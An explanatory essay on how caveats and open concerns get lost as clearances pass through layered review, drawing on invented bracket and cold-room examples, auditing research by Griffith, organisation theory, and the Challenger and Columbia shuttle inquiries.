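# How one expert's sign-off can hide open concerns in layered review

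## What does a sign-off tell the people who rely on it?

In layered review, several people or bodies review something, and the later ones receive the results of the earlier ones. Construction projects, hospitals, space programmes and AI developers all use some form of it, since their decisions usually involve too much for one person to examine. On a new building, a structural engineer checks the steel, an electrical engineer checks the wiring, and someone who checked neither decides whether the building can open. The engineers' findings mostly reach that person as short verdicts, such as "approved", "no objection" or "cleared".

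In an invented example, a factory wants to hang a water tank from a steel bracket, and the project manager asks an engineer whether the bracket will carry two tonnes. She does the calculation, finds a comfortable margin and replies that it's fine for two tonnes hanging still. She adds that she hasn't checked vibration, which can crack steel under loads it would otherwise hold for decades, and that somebody should check it before anything with a motor goes up there. The manager writes "Bracket: cleared" on the review form and signs it. A year later, another team needs a place for a pump, which weighs less than the tank. They find the form, take "cleared" to cover any load, and hang the pump.

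The engineer's judgement that the bracket gave no reason to stop is a *clearance*, which can be formal or informal. Hers was an email. The manager's signed entry is a *sign-off*, the recorded act by which a person or body lets a matter go forward. The *scope* of the clearance is the question, version and conditions it covers, in this case this bracket, two tonnes and no movement. Her remark about vibration is a *caveat*, a stated limit on the clearance. The vibration problem is an *open concern*, a doubt, untested condition or unfinished analysis that somebody has noticed but not settled. The pump team are *downstream reviewers*, people who receive an earlier verdict and act on it. The engineer's answer was still correct after the pump went up, because the question she was asked did not involve a pump.

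### Three things a sign-off may mean

A bare "cleared" can stand for at least three claims:

- I examined all of it and found it safe.
- I examined part of it, and that part is safe.
- I know of no reason to stop.

The pump team acted as if the engineer had examined everything, though she had examined only part. The manager had calculated nothing himself, so the most he could honestly claim from his own knowledge was that he knew of no reason to stop, and he could not claim this for a pump.

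Accountants have separate wordings for these claims. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for practitioners who vouch for something other than past financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report. In a "reasonable assurance" engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states positively that the information meets the criteria "in all material respects". Even this is not a claim to have examined everything. If something kept the practitioner from examining a part that could matter, they cannot give an unqualified conclusion. They must either decline to give a conclusion or write that it holds "except for" the possible effects of the gap. In a "limited assurance" engagement, the practitioner does less work and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention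 to suggest a material misstatement. They must also tell readers that this gives substantially lower assurance than a reasonable assurance engagement. The standard also requires a warning when the criteria served a specific purpose and the result may not suit another one. The pump team needed that warning, but a form with a single box for "cleared" has no room for it.

Building contracts address the ambiguity by listing what an approval does not mean. *Reviewing Shop Drawings* (West, 2003) quotes the standard clause of the American Institute of Architects (AIA) on shop drawings, the drawings of individual steel pieces that a fabricator submits before making them. Under the clause, the architect checks only whether the drawings conform to the design. Dimensions and quantities remain the contractor's responsibility, and approval of one item is not approval of an assembly that contains it. West,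 an engineer with nearly thirty years of experience checking such drawings, reads the first sheets closely to find out whether the person who drew them understands the job, and expects a few in-depth checks to settle whether the connections are sound. If he catches an error outside his task, he reports it on the understanding that he "has not used this depth of scrutiny throughout". A reader who doesn't share that understanding could easily conclude from one reported dimension error that he had been checking dimensions throughout.

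These disclaimers also have a legal history. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Shop Drawing Review*, the AIA revised its contract twice after *Jaeger v. Henningson*, a 1983 case in which a US federal appeals court held designers liable, and the new wording may have been an attempt to avoid that liability. Wording written for that purpose can make clear who pays for a mistake without telling the next reviewer which dimensions nobody has checked.

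### Why relying on specialists is reasonable

Redoing an expert's work, as the pump team could have done with the engineer's, is unworkable as a general policy for downstream reviewers. The philosopher John Hardwig explains why in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He considers a person B who holds no evidence for a belief but has good reasons to think that another person, A, has good reasons for it, because A is competent and has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that B's belief is rational, even if B could never carry out the inquiry, could not judge its quality and might not understand the result. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would count as irrational. Somebody who refused to defer to anyone would also end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than somebody who deferred.

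Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The authors then split into five groups, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated the 47 they needed. Hardwig reports that many of them would not have known how a given number in their own paper was produced. No author could have produced the result alone, but he thinks it would be absurd to say that nobody knows it.

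B's reasons for trusting A are evidence about A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. So a chain of people who each trust the previous one is sound only if it ends with somebody who holds the evidence. B can sensibly ask another expert whether A is any good, but B is then relying on that expert too. Hardwig does allow a layman to refuse to defer when the expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving way to social pressure.

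None of those grounds for distrust applies to the bracket engineer. In Hardwig's formula, B comes to believe the same claim that A has reasons to believe. In the bracket case, the claim changed along the way. The engineer had evidence that the bracket would hold two tonnes at rest, but the pump team came to believe that it would hold a running pump. Nobody had evidence for that, although everyone in the chain had trusted a competent colleague. So Hardwig's defence of deference justifies a downstream reviewer's trust only within the scope of the clearance.

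Checking the scope of a sign-off usually takes much less expertise than checking the work behind it. The pump team may have been unable to do a fatigue analysis, but they could have asked what the sign-off covered. This has limits, since somebody has to know that vibration matters, and sometimes only the specialist does.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

If the person who signs depends on the person who knows, it becomes unclear which of them is deciding. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) model this problem, calling the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. A superior can hold the first without the second. She always has the right to overrule a subordinate, but if he is much better informed and wants roughly what she wants, she would be replacing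 an informed choice with a guess.

In the model a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical at the outset, some of them bad. By spending effort, the superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she finds out, she picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only he finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. On average it is worth *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. If neither finds out, nothing happens. With *g(E)* as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

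*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*.

As a made-up example, if *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the superior makes an informed choice in 20% of cases, although an organisation chart would show her deciding all of them. In 72% she accepts the subordinate's proposal on trust, and in the remaining 8% neither of them is informed.

A superior's gain from checking a little more is proportional to *(1 − eα)B*, where *e* is her subordinate's diligence and *α* is how closely his interests match hers. If both are 0.9, this expression equals 0.19*B*. If his interests match hers less closely (*α* = 0.5), it rises to 0.55*B*. The better the specialist, the less she gains from checking him, so a superior who stops checking a good one isn't being lazy. Aghion and Tirole also find that she checks each subordinate less when she has more of them to supervise, and that she is more likely to rubber-stamp urgent decisions.

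The model is about choosing profitable projects, and some of its assumptions fit safety review badly. It assumes that accepting the subordinate's proposal is never worse for the superior than doing nothing, which a safety reviewer can't assume. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption and let one of the plausible projects be harmful. If the subordinate has what they call hard information, which the superior can verify once she has it, she can withhold approval until he shows her something that rules out the harmful project. If his information is soft, she can't verify it and has only his suggestion. The word "cleared" on a form is soft information, and attaching the calculation behind it would make it much easier to verify.

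The bracket case also lacks the conflict of interest that the model depends on. The engineer, the manager and the pump team all wanted the bracket to hold. A gap in information was enough to separate formal from real authority, and it gave effective control over the pump decision to an engineer who didn't know it was being made.

### Three kinds of review chain

How a verdict reaches the next person depends on how the reviews are arranged. One common arrangement is a series of gates, where a matter must pass one reviewer before it reaches the next. *Review vs Approval* (2024), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes one for construction documents. The contractor checks quantities, dimensions and the sequence of work, and the architect or engineer of record checks technical conformance. NIH's own reviewers then check whether the work will function and can be maintained.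 For the most common kind of document, they also check that the earlier reviews were done properly. NIH prefers its reviewers to wait for the architect's or engineer's result, but they often work in parallel because of project schedules.

Each reviewer checks different things, so layered review works only if all of them know what the others checked. What a review covers is not fully settled, however. In *Does a Contractor Need to Review Subcontractor Submittals?*, Koger (2022) asks contractors what, if anything, their review signifies when they pass documents on to the architect.

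A *handoff* differs because it moves responsibility from one person or team to another, along with some information about the patient or task. When the night doctor goes home, the day doctor becomes responsible for the patient. In the building contract, the contractor stays responsible for the dimensions after the architect approves the drawings, and can still answer questions about them. After a handoff, the person who had the doubt may be asleep or working on something else, and the newcomer knows only what came across in the conversation or the notes.

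In the third arrangement, several specialists report to one decision-maker, who has to combine what they tell her. Hardwig sketches a network of this sort. A knows *m* and B knows *n*. C takes *m* from A and infers *o*. D takes *n* from B and *o* from C, and infers *p* from the two together. E learns *p* from D. Suppose A established *m* only for temperatures below 30 degrees, while C's step to *o* needs it to hold at 40. Each specialist has done sound work, but A's result doesn't support C's step. D never handles *m*, and E handles only *p*, so neither can catch the mismatch.

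Real processes mix these arrangements. In a hospital, specialists can report to a surgeon, who later hands the patient to a ward. The bracket went through a small gate (engineer, then manager), followed by something close to a handoff that lasted a year and had a form in the middle.

### Hazards nobody noticed and concerns that got lost

The pump might still have failed if nobody had thought about vibration. That problem would need different remedies, such as more testing or better theory, because a better form can't pass on a doubt that nobody had.

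Research on disasters doesn't always distinguish warnings that nobody recognised from warnings that somebody recognised but that were then filtered out. The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in the 1970s that disasters have an "incubation period", often years long, in which events at odds with accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, quotes him restricting the idea to events that people failed to perceive or misperceived. If the only cause was a bad response to a warning that people had recognised, he was inclined to call the result an accident. A concern lost in review falls between the two, because one person recognised the warning but the people who made the decision never perceived it. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes warning signals as "filtered out or not recognized as such", which groups two different problems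 together, since a signal can be filtered out only after somebody has seen it.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* divides things more finely. At Enron, people misread the signals because they seemed consistent with what the organisation believed. At Barings Bank, people noticed the signals and did not act on them. With the Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, no one had the full range of information. Even "noticed but not acted on" covers two situations, because the people who could have acted may have known of the concern and dismissed it, or may never have heard of it. Only the latter is a lost concern, and it takes three facts together to establish one:

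1. Somebody held an open concern.
2. A verdict went forward without it.
3. Later reviewers relied on that verdict.

Either of two changes to the bracket story would stop it from being an example of a sign-off hiding a concern. If the manager had copied the caveat onto the form, and the pump team had read it and gone ahead anyway, they would have overruled the concern. That may well be a worse decision, but no information would have been lost. If the pump team had analysed the vibration themselves, they would have made an *independent check*, one that starts from the evidence and not from the earlier verdict, and the bare word "cleared" would have done no harm. The concern doesn't have to be right for the story to count. The bracket might hold the pump for forty years, and the pump team would still have hung it there without knowing what the engineer knew. The story also counts even if nobody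 deliberately hid anything.

Evidence for a lost concern should date from before the outcome, if possible. After a failure, people find it easier to remember having had doubts, and anyone reading the old file will see a warning in what was then one remark among hundreds. Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly with knowledge they didn't have. An email or a test log can show that somebody held the concern, and the signed form can show that it was left out. It is hardest to prove that someone relied on the sign-off, because people seldom write down what they did not check.

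## How does an open concern disappear as a clearance is passed on?

In the bracket example, the caveat disappeared in one step, when the manager reduced an email to one word. Larger organisations usually pass a clearance through several documents, each shorter than the last and written by a different person. The caveat can disappear even if every writer makes sensible cuts.

### One note in four versions

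In another invented example, a health authority plans to keep vaccines in a cold room at a rural clinic. The vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 °C, so the authority asks a refrigeration engineer how long the room stays cold if the power fails. She switches the power off, takes readings and writes this note:

> With the power off on a 12 °C day in March, the room stayed below 8 °C for about six hours. I'm fairly confident of that for those conditions. I haven't tested the room in summer, when I'd expect a shorter time. The door seal also looks worn, and someone should check it before any vaccine goes in.

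Her two caveats concern the summer and the seal. Three other people then rewrite her findings.

| Document | Wording | What the writer left out | Why the cut seemed reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team summary | "Cold room holds temperature for six hours without power (tested March). Summer performance and door seal to be confirmed." | "About", the 12 °C day, her expectation of a shorter time in summer, and the deadline for checking the seal | Nine specialists had to fit on two pages, and anyone who wanted more could open the note |
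| Status table | "Cold room: 6 h. Green. Minor items TBC." | What the items were | Nothing had failed a test, and an amber cell would have meant calling a meeting |
| Decision paper | "All technical reviews are complete. The cold room protects stock for six hours in a power cut." | That anything was still open | The directors wanted one page, and every cell in the table was green |

The directors read only the decision paper. They decide not to buy a permanent generator for the clinic because a technician can bring a portable one within five hours.

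A reader comparing each document with the one before it would find little to object to until the last, which changed "minor items TBC" to "complete". Even that change was understandable, because "minor" next to a green cell suggests routine paperwork. Only a reader who compared the decision paper with the original note would notice that a measurement from one cool day had become an assurance about every power cut.

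### How shortening changes a judgement

At each stage, someone drew a conclusion from the evidence and passed on only the conclusion. March and Simon (1993) call this *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations*, a classic of organisation theory first published in 1958. Some of this is unavoidable, because no authority could send its directors every temperature log. However, a director told only "six hours" can ask whether the engineer is competent, but not whether six hours is a sensible figure for July. Adding the words "on a 12 °C day" would have made that question possible without the full log.

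The green cell also doesn't show how sure the engineer was. The engineer was "fairly confident", but the cell would look the same if they had been certain. This matters more when a decision depends on several clearances. If nine specialists are each 90% sure of their verdict and their errors are independent, the status table will show nine green cells, but the chance that all nine are right is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

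The verdict then spread beyond its scope, although nobody decided to extend it. Removing a condition from a sentence shortens it and broadens its claim. When "six hours on a cool day" is cut to "six hours", a claim about cool days becomes a claim about the whole year. An editor who is only trying to save space will therefore tend to strengthen a text's claims without having formed an opinion on the subject.

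### Loose ends after the clearance

"Summer performance and door seal to be confirmed" has no owner and no date. The engineer had also been vague about the owner, writing that "someone" should check the seal, but she had said it must be done before any vaccine went in. The clinic may now assume that she is coming back to do it, while she assumes that the clinic's maintenance staff are handling it. An item like this can stay on a list for months without anybody neglecting a task they knew was theirs.

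People also read silence as assent. The project team copies the status table to all nine specialists and asks for corrections by Friday. The engineer doesn't reply, and the team takes this as agreement. She may agree with the green cell, but she may also have seen "TBC" and concluded that her caveats had been kept, or she may have been on holiday.

In May, the clinic cuts a second door into the cold room so that staff can load it from the car park. The six-hour figure came from a test of the room when it had one door. The table cell stays green because the builders don't know about the test and the person who maintains the table doesn't know about the door. Even if the engineer's note had reached the directors word for word, it could have misled them by the summer.

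In June, a pharmacist asks whether six hours is realistic in a heatwave. The project manager tells her that the room has passed its review, and asks what evidence she has that it would fail. She has none, because nobody has tested the room in summer, and doing so now would mean emptying it. Before the clearance, the missing test was a reason to wait, but the sign-off has moved the burden of proof to the pharmacist, who now needs the results of that test to support her concern.

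### Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints of its solid rocket boosters, but hot gas had been eroding them on earlier flights. The Rogers Commission, a presidential inquiry, investigated the accident. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared it with the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

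NASA ranked shuttle components by the consequences of their failure, and it once placed the booster joint in the top category, Criticality 1. The agency later moved the joint down to 1-R, for "redundant". Engineers and managers wrongly assumed that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed. In the month before the launch, the joint was removed from NASA's problem-reporting system as "closed out", although engineers were still working on a permanent fix.

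A concern about cold weather had also gone unresolved for a year. In January 1985, a shuttle flew after three nights of unprecedented cold on the launch pad. When the boosters came back, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the primary O-ring and reached the secondary one. They realised that they needed data on how temperature affected erosion. But the work had low priority because the erosion was within past experience, the second ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. On the eve of the Challenger launch, they still had no test data on the effect of temperature.

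Before each flight, NASA held a series of Flight Readiness Reviews, which ended with the signatures of everyone responsible. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers knew less about anomalies at each successive stage, because presentations had to become shorter and each level had to reach a consensus. Top managers depended on the engineers at the bottom for the analysis. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which the Board drew on, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing things without anyone having to hide them. The Rogers Commission found that the reviews had merely affirmed the existing engineering risk assessments. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded that the reviews had worked as designed and could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that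 project management had already accepted.

The evening before the launch, with record cold in the forecast, engineers at the booster contractor, Morton-Thiokol, recommended a delay. Thirty-four people discussed it by telephone for two and a half hours. Engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but this time managers asked them to show that it was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, later said that he had no data to quantify his worry, but "I knew it was away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, voted without the engineers and reversed the recommendation. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. The engineers who still objected testified later that management's authority had intimidated them, that they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide, and that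 they lacked the numbers to object further. Others with relevant information had kept quiet earlier in the call because they did not specialize in the O-rings or had not worked on them recently.

Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. The Board uses the Rogers Commission's phrase "Silent Safety System" to describe a safety staff that budget cuts had left without influence or independence.

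Only part of this is a lost concern in the sense used here. The NASA managers on the call heard the objection and rejected it, so at their level it was overruled. But someone had told the astronauts that the cold was not a problem. The Rogers Commission concluded more generally that critical information about technical problems was not passed effectively up the hierarchy. Its evidence is stronger than most, because the booster engineers had documented their growing concern before the accident.

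When erosion first appeared, engineers analyzed it and judged that the design could tolerate it, so it is too simple to say that managers filtered out a truth the engineers knew. Later erosion then seemed to confirm that the joint was behaving as predicted. Several flights without trouble followed incidents, so both engineers and managers were getting mixed signals. For this reason, the Board rejects the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, in which the player knows that the next shot may kill. By January 1986, the engineers who wanted a delay were arguing against a clearance that their own profession had helped to write. The Board found the same reversal of the burden of proof during Columbia's last flight in 2003.

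### What auditors do with a specialist's memo

Accident inquiries study cases that ended in disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often writers remove caveats when nothing goes wrong. Financial auditing offers some evidence from ordinary work. Many values in company accounts, such as the worth of a business bought years ago, have no market price to check against. Auditors ask a valuation specialist to examine the assumptions behind such a figure. The specialist writes a memo, and the auditors decide whether to accept the figure.

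Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, interviewed 28 auditors with long experience of working with valuation specialists. Twenty-four said that the audit team edits and finalises the specialist's memo. The team clarifies wording, adds references to other audit work and deletes material it considers extraneous, including statements that contradict the rest of the file. One manager explained that specialists are not used to writing for inspectors: "A loaded sentence or two, they'll take those out or fine tune them more." He insisted that the result does not change. Griffith points out that next year's team then cannot learn about the deleted concern.

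Eighteen of the auditors described explicit caveats in specialists' memos, of three types:

- An *open item* is an input that the specialist did not test because the audit team had agreed to do so.
- A *reservation* is a doubt that came out of the specialist's own testing. In one example, a client assumed growth of 3% a year for five years and then 20%.
- A *recommendation* is a change that the client should make to its method.

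Some of these caveats are left out of the final document. A manager said that under her firm's policy, recommendations "would never ever be in a final conclusion", because including them "just leaves outstanding questions". A partner said that his team sometimes disposed of caveats by declaring them immaterial. This can be proper, since auditors know how large an error would have to be to matter and specialists often don't. But some interviewees thought that specialists wrote caveats mainly to limit their own responsibility, a belief that makes a real warning easier to dismiss. Nine of the 28 also reported uncertainty about which tasks belonged to the specialist and which to the auditor, similar to the case of the worn door seal.

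Audit teams also decide which client information to send to the specialist and which of the specialist's questions to pass on to the client. One partner said that holding back a question was part of client service if the team thought it already knew the answer. A specialist who sees less of the client's information may have fewer doubts to put in the memo.

Griffith finds overall that auditors tend to make specialists' work conform to the audit team's existing view. Her evidence is what auditors remembered and chose to tell her. She did not compare drafts with final memos, so her evidence can't be used to calculate what share of caveats disappears or how many of the deleted ones mattered. *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (Griffith, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) is again based on 28 auditors, probably the same ones, and adds 14 valuation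 specialists. She reaches the same conclusion and writes that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight".

### A caveat in plain sight

In the second half of her dissertation, Griffith tested whether keeping the caveat in the document solves the problem. Each of 78 senior auditors from three of the four largest accounting firms reviewed a file in which a company valued its business at $670 million. This was above the $590 million in its books, so the company reported no loss. All five assumptions behind the valuation were within a reasonable range, but four were near the end that raised the value. Making any one of them less optimistic left the value above $590 million, but changing three together could bring it below.

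Half the auditors received a memo in which a specialist said only that the two assumptions the specialist had tested were reasonable. The other half received the same memo with an added sentence noting that both assumptions were at the aggressive end. After finishing the case, the auditors rated the expertise and objectivity of whoever had prepared the company's valuation. Griffith then split the auditors at the median into those who found the preparer less credible and those who found the preparer more so.

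| Preparer's credibility | Memo | Valid concerns listed (average) | Likelihood that the value is fair (0–10) | Would recommend an adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | With caveat | 3.28 | 4.55 | 55% |
| Lower | Without caveat | 2.86 | 5.53 | 39% |
| Higher | With caveat | 1.62 | 7.00 | 13% |
| Higher | Without caveat | 2.40 | 6.12 | 22% |

The caveat seems to have helped auditors who already had some doubt about the preparer, although the gap between 55% and 39% could be due to chance. Auditors who trusted the preparer did slightly worse on average with the caveat than without it, but Griffith's planned comparison did not test that difference. All four groups gave almost equal ratings, around 6 out of 10, for how far management had biased the valuation, so the auditors who recommended no adjustment had mostly noticed the bias but not acted on it.

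Griffith did not assign the credibility ratings at random, so an auditor's judgement of the valuation could have influenced the later rating of the person behind it. She looked for signs of this, such as whether the caveat had lowered the ratings, and found none. *When Do Auditors Use Specialists' Work to Improve Problem Representations* (Griffith, 2018) reports two experiments with a similar pattern. A specialist's remark about aggressive assumptions improved auditors' judgements only if something else in the situation, such as higher risk, gave them a reason to think hard about it.

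Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, note that some studies find auditors relying too much on specialists, without testing the underlying data and assumptions, while others find auditors ignoring specialists' work. Both habits can leave a specialist's caveat out of the file, which then records only that the figure is "reasonable". An auditor who relies too much on the specialist accepts the conclusion without reading further, and one who has already decided that the figure is fine uses only the parts of the memo that agree.

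It is less clear how much harm this does. Barr-Pulliam, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023), in *Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists*, analysed US inspection data from 2006 to 2018. Inspectors found more deficiencies in the audit process when auditors had used specialists, but the companies audited with specialists were not more likely to restate their accounts later. Perhaps most of the caveats that auditors drop would not have changed the figures, or perhaps restatements are too rare and too slow to reveal the ones that would have. The data also cannot show that specialists caused the deficiencies, because auditors use specialists more for large clients and complex estimates, where inspectors have more to criticise anyway.

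### When a warning grows

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) show that doubt can grow as well as shrink as it is passed on. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then talked about it with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on. The researchers transcribed the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information from one person to the next.

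In a typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and three reached the last, all distorted. Speakers along the way added seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Losses were heaviest at the start, and after that each piece had roughly a one-in-five chance of being lost at every step. At that rate, a detail would have about an even chance of surviving three steps (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The kind of information made no significant difference to its chances. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position 87% was missing.

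The tone of the messages was more durable than their content, and it became more negative. Statements about triclosan's harms outlasted statements about its benefits, so their share of the conversation grew. Speakers who thought triclosan was risky tended to drop the reassuring statements, and those who thought it safe tended to drop the alarming ones, although this correlation was modest (0.25). The listeners then moved towards the tone of what they had heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple formula,

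*α = α₀ + s(σ − α₀)*,

where *α₀* is how risky a person thought triclosan was before the conversation, *α* is how risky they think it is afterwards, *σ* is the negative share of the positive and negative statements they heard, and *s* measures how easily they are influenced. The researchers estimated *s* at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.53, and would then pass on a more negative message than before. In computer simulations of longer chains, even a neutral message usually ended up strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on what the people in the chain believed at the outset.

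This makes it hard to claim that people generally lose warnings when they pass information on. Whether a warning fades or grows seems to depend on who is in the chain. If most of the people between a specialist and a decision-maker expect approval, they might drop the caveats and keep the reassurance, as in the cold-room example. In a chain of worried people, a small caveat might reach the top as a reason to cancel the project. Both scenarios are extrapolations, because the participants were chatting about a chemical, with no documents, deadline or decision to make, and weren't responsible for the accuracy of what they passed on.

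A warning can become stronger as it is passed on and still lose the open concern. If three alarmed colleagues had told the directors that "the engineers are really worried about the cold room", the directors might well have postponed the opening. But they would still not have known that somebody needed to look at the door seal and repeat the test on a hot day.

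## What have accident inquiries found about reliance on one specialist?

The night before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers heard the engineers object and overruled them. In January 2003, foam damaged the shuttle Columbia. Before the engineers had presented any analysis, a specialist whom managers trusted told them the damage would not be a problem. Many of the engineers' concerns never reached those managers.

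### Foam on Columbia's wing

Columbia lifted off on 16 January. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

Two materials protected the wing from heat. Brittle tiles covered the underside, and panels of a composite called reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) formed the leading edge. The launch footage was too poor to show which material the foam had hit.

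NASA had cleared shuttles to fly despite foam loss several times before. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a large piece came off the same part of the tank in 1983, and managers marked the problem as closed because technicians had repaired the shuttle's tiles. The paperwork for the next flight did not address why the foam had come off. In 1992, one NASA office closed a similar incident as an "accepted flight risk", while another closed it as "not considered a flight or safety issue". After foam came off again in October 2002, managers let two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, fly before a report on the cause was due.

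Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team for Columbia's flight, had attended the review that accepted the October foam loss. When she reread its reasoning during the flight, she told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". She mainly worried about whether the reasoning would hold up for the next launch.

### What the tile expert said

Shuttle managers regarded Calvin Schomburg, an engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center, as their expert on heat protection. On the morning of 21 January, he emailed other engineering managers that a hit to the heat protection "should not be a problem". That day, three senior managers, including Ham, mentioned conversations in which he had told them that any tile damage would be a matter for maintenance after landing and that nobody needed to photograph the wing.

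Schomburg knew about tiles but was not an expert on RCC. The Board found that neither he nor the managers distinguished carefully between the two materials, so nobody questioned the limits of his expertise.

Schomburg's email of 22 January was more careful. Ham had asked two colleagues whether they could say that foam of any size was too light to do dangerous damage. One of them, Ralph Roe, passed the question to Schomburg, who said they could not. He wrote that a large enough piece could damage a tile so badly that heat would burn through the shuttle's skin, with "loss of vehicle and crew". He thought this could happen at about 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside. But he recalled two or three earlier hits by pieces this large, which had gouged only two or three tiles, and he expected nothing worse this time.

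If the danger depended on which tiles the foam had hit, there was good reason to find out which ones, but Schomburg told colleagues the same day that photographs were unnecessary.

Ham's other colleague, Lambert Austin, also answered no in an email directly to her, which named the RCC panels among the most critical areas. The Board concludes from these emails that the key managers were right to ask whether this strike had enough energy to cause a burn-through. They had acknowledged the danger and identified RCC as a place where it might arise, but they did little to follow it up.

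Deference to Schomburg explains only part of what happened. The Board writes that managers welcomed his opinion and sought no others, but Ham had Austin's warning in writing. Others also offered reassurance. On 17 January, before any analysis had started, a contractor's manager wrote that the debris did not look big enough to seriously threaten the RCC, and that the manager responsible for RCC agreed. Schomburg's advice may have mattered mostly because it confirmed what managers already believed about foam.

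### A model far outside its tests

Meanwhile, a group of NASA and contractor engineers called the Debris Assessment Team was estimating the damage. For the tiles they used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep a projectile will penetrate. The predicted depth is proportional to

*d*(*L/d*)⁰·⁴⁵,

where *d* is the projectile's diameter and *L* its length. Other terms cover its density and speed, and the strength and density of the tile.

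Engineers had checked Crater against tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and its valid range for the diameter *d* ended at 2 inches. For Columbia, the team entered 6 inches for a piece of foam with an estimated volume of 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest volume tested. The equation still produces a depth for a 6-inch projectile, and a reader who sees only that depth can't tell that the diameter was outside the valid range.

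Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which was alarming. The team discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in past tests and did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests had used only small projectiles, so they could not show that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a large one. According to the Board, nobody knew how precise the model was outside its limits. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this analysis. He did not consult the more experienced analysts in California who had previously done or overseen such work.

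For the RCC, the team used a similar formula that engineers had tested in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It indicated that debris would penetrate at angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit the RCC, the angle was 21 degrees. Since foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that the panel would survive. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the RCC further.

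### Three requests for a photograph

Pictures of Columbia in orbit could have narrowed the uncertainty, and three requests for them set out through NASA:

- On 17 January, the head of the group that analysed launch footage asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center.
- On 21 January, a contractor's manager phoned Austin because his employees on the Debris Assessment Team were concerned.
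- Later that day, Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, emailed his own superiors in engineering. He wrote that without better images, the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, which began planning to take pictures. On 22 January, Ham called off the effort, 90 minutes after Hale's call had started it. She had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and all of them had said no. She had not asked the Debris Assessment Team, and she later said publicly that she had not known its members wanted pictures.

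The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, although it was partly a response to the earlier one. A contractor's manager told the other co-chair that only a "mandatory need" would justify pictures. When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. To prove they needed the pictures, they first had to assess the damage, which was what they wanted the pictures for. Rocha drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

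Ham and Schomburg also both said that little or nothing could be done about serious damage, but this was an assumption. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to study whether a second shuttle could have collected the crew or the astronauts could have patched the wing. The Board thought a rescue or repair might have brought the crew home.

### From the briefing to the minutes

On the morning of 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the team's results that some had to stand in the hallway. The results then went through several versions within about two hours.

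| Version | What it contained |
| --- | --- |
| The team's briefing to Don McCormack, manager of the engineering support room, at 7:00 | No safety problem in five scenarios, and a sixth unfinished. Great uncertainty about where the foam had hit, and a warning that Crater was working far outside its data. Little about RCC. |
| McCormack's spoken summary to the Mission Management Team, which met at 8:00 | No predicted burn-through, one case still to run, "a lot of uncertainty" about size, place and angle. Crater introduced as the "official evaluation tool". No problem expected if the foam had hit RCC. |
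| Ham's restatement at the meeting | "No issue for this mission", only possible repairs after landing. |
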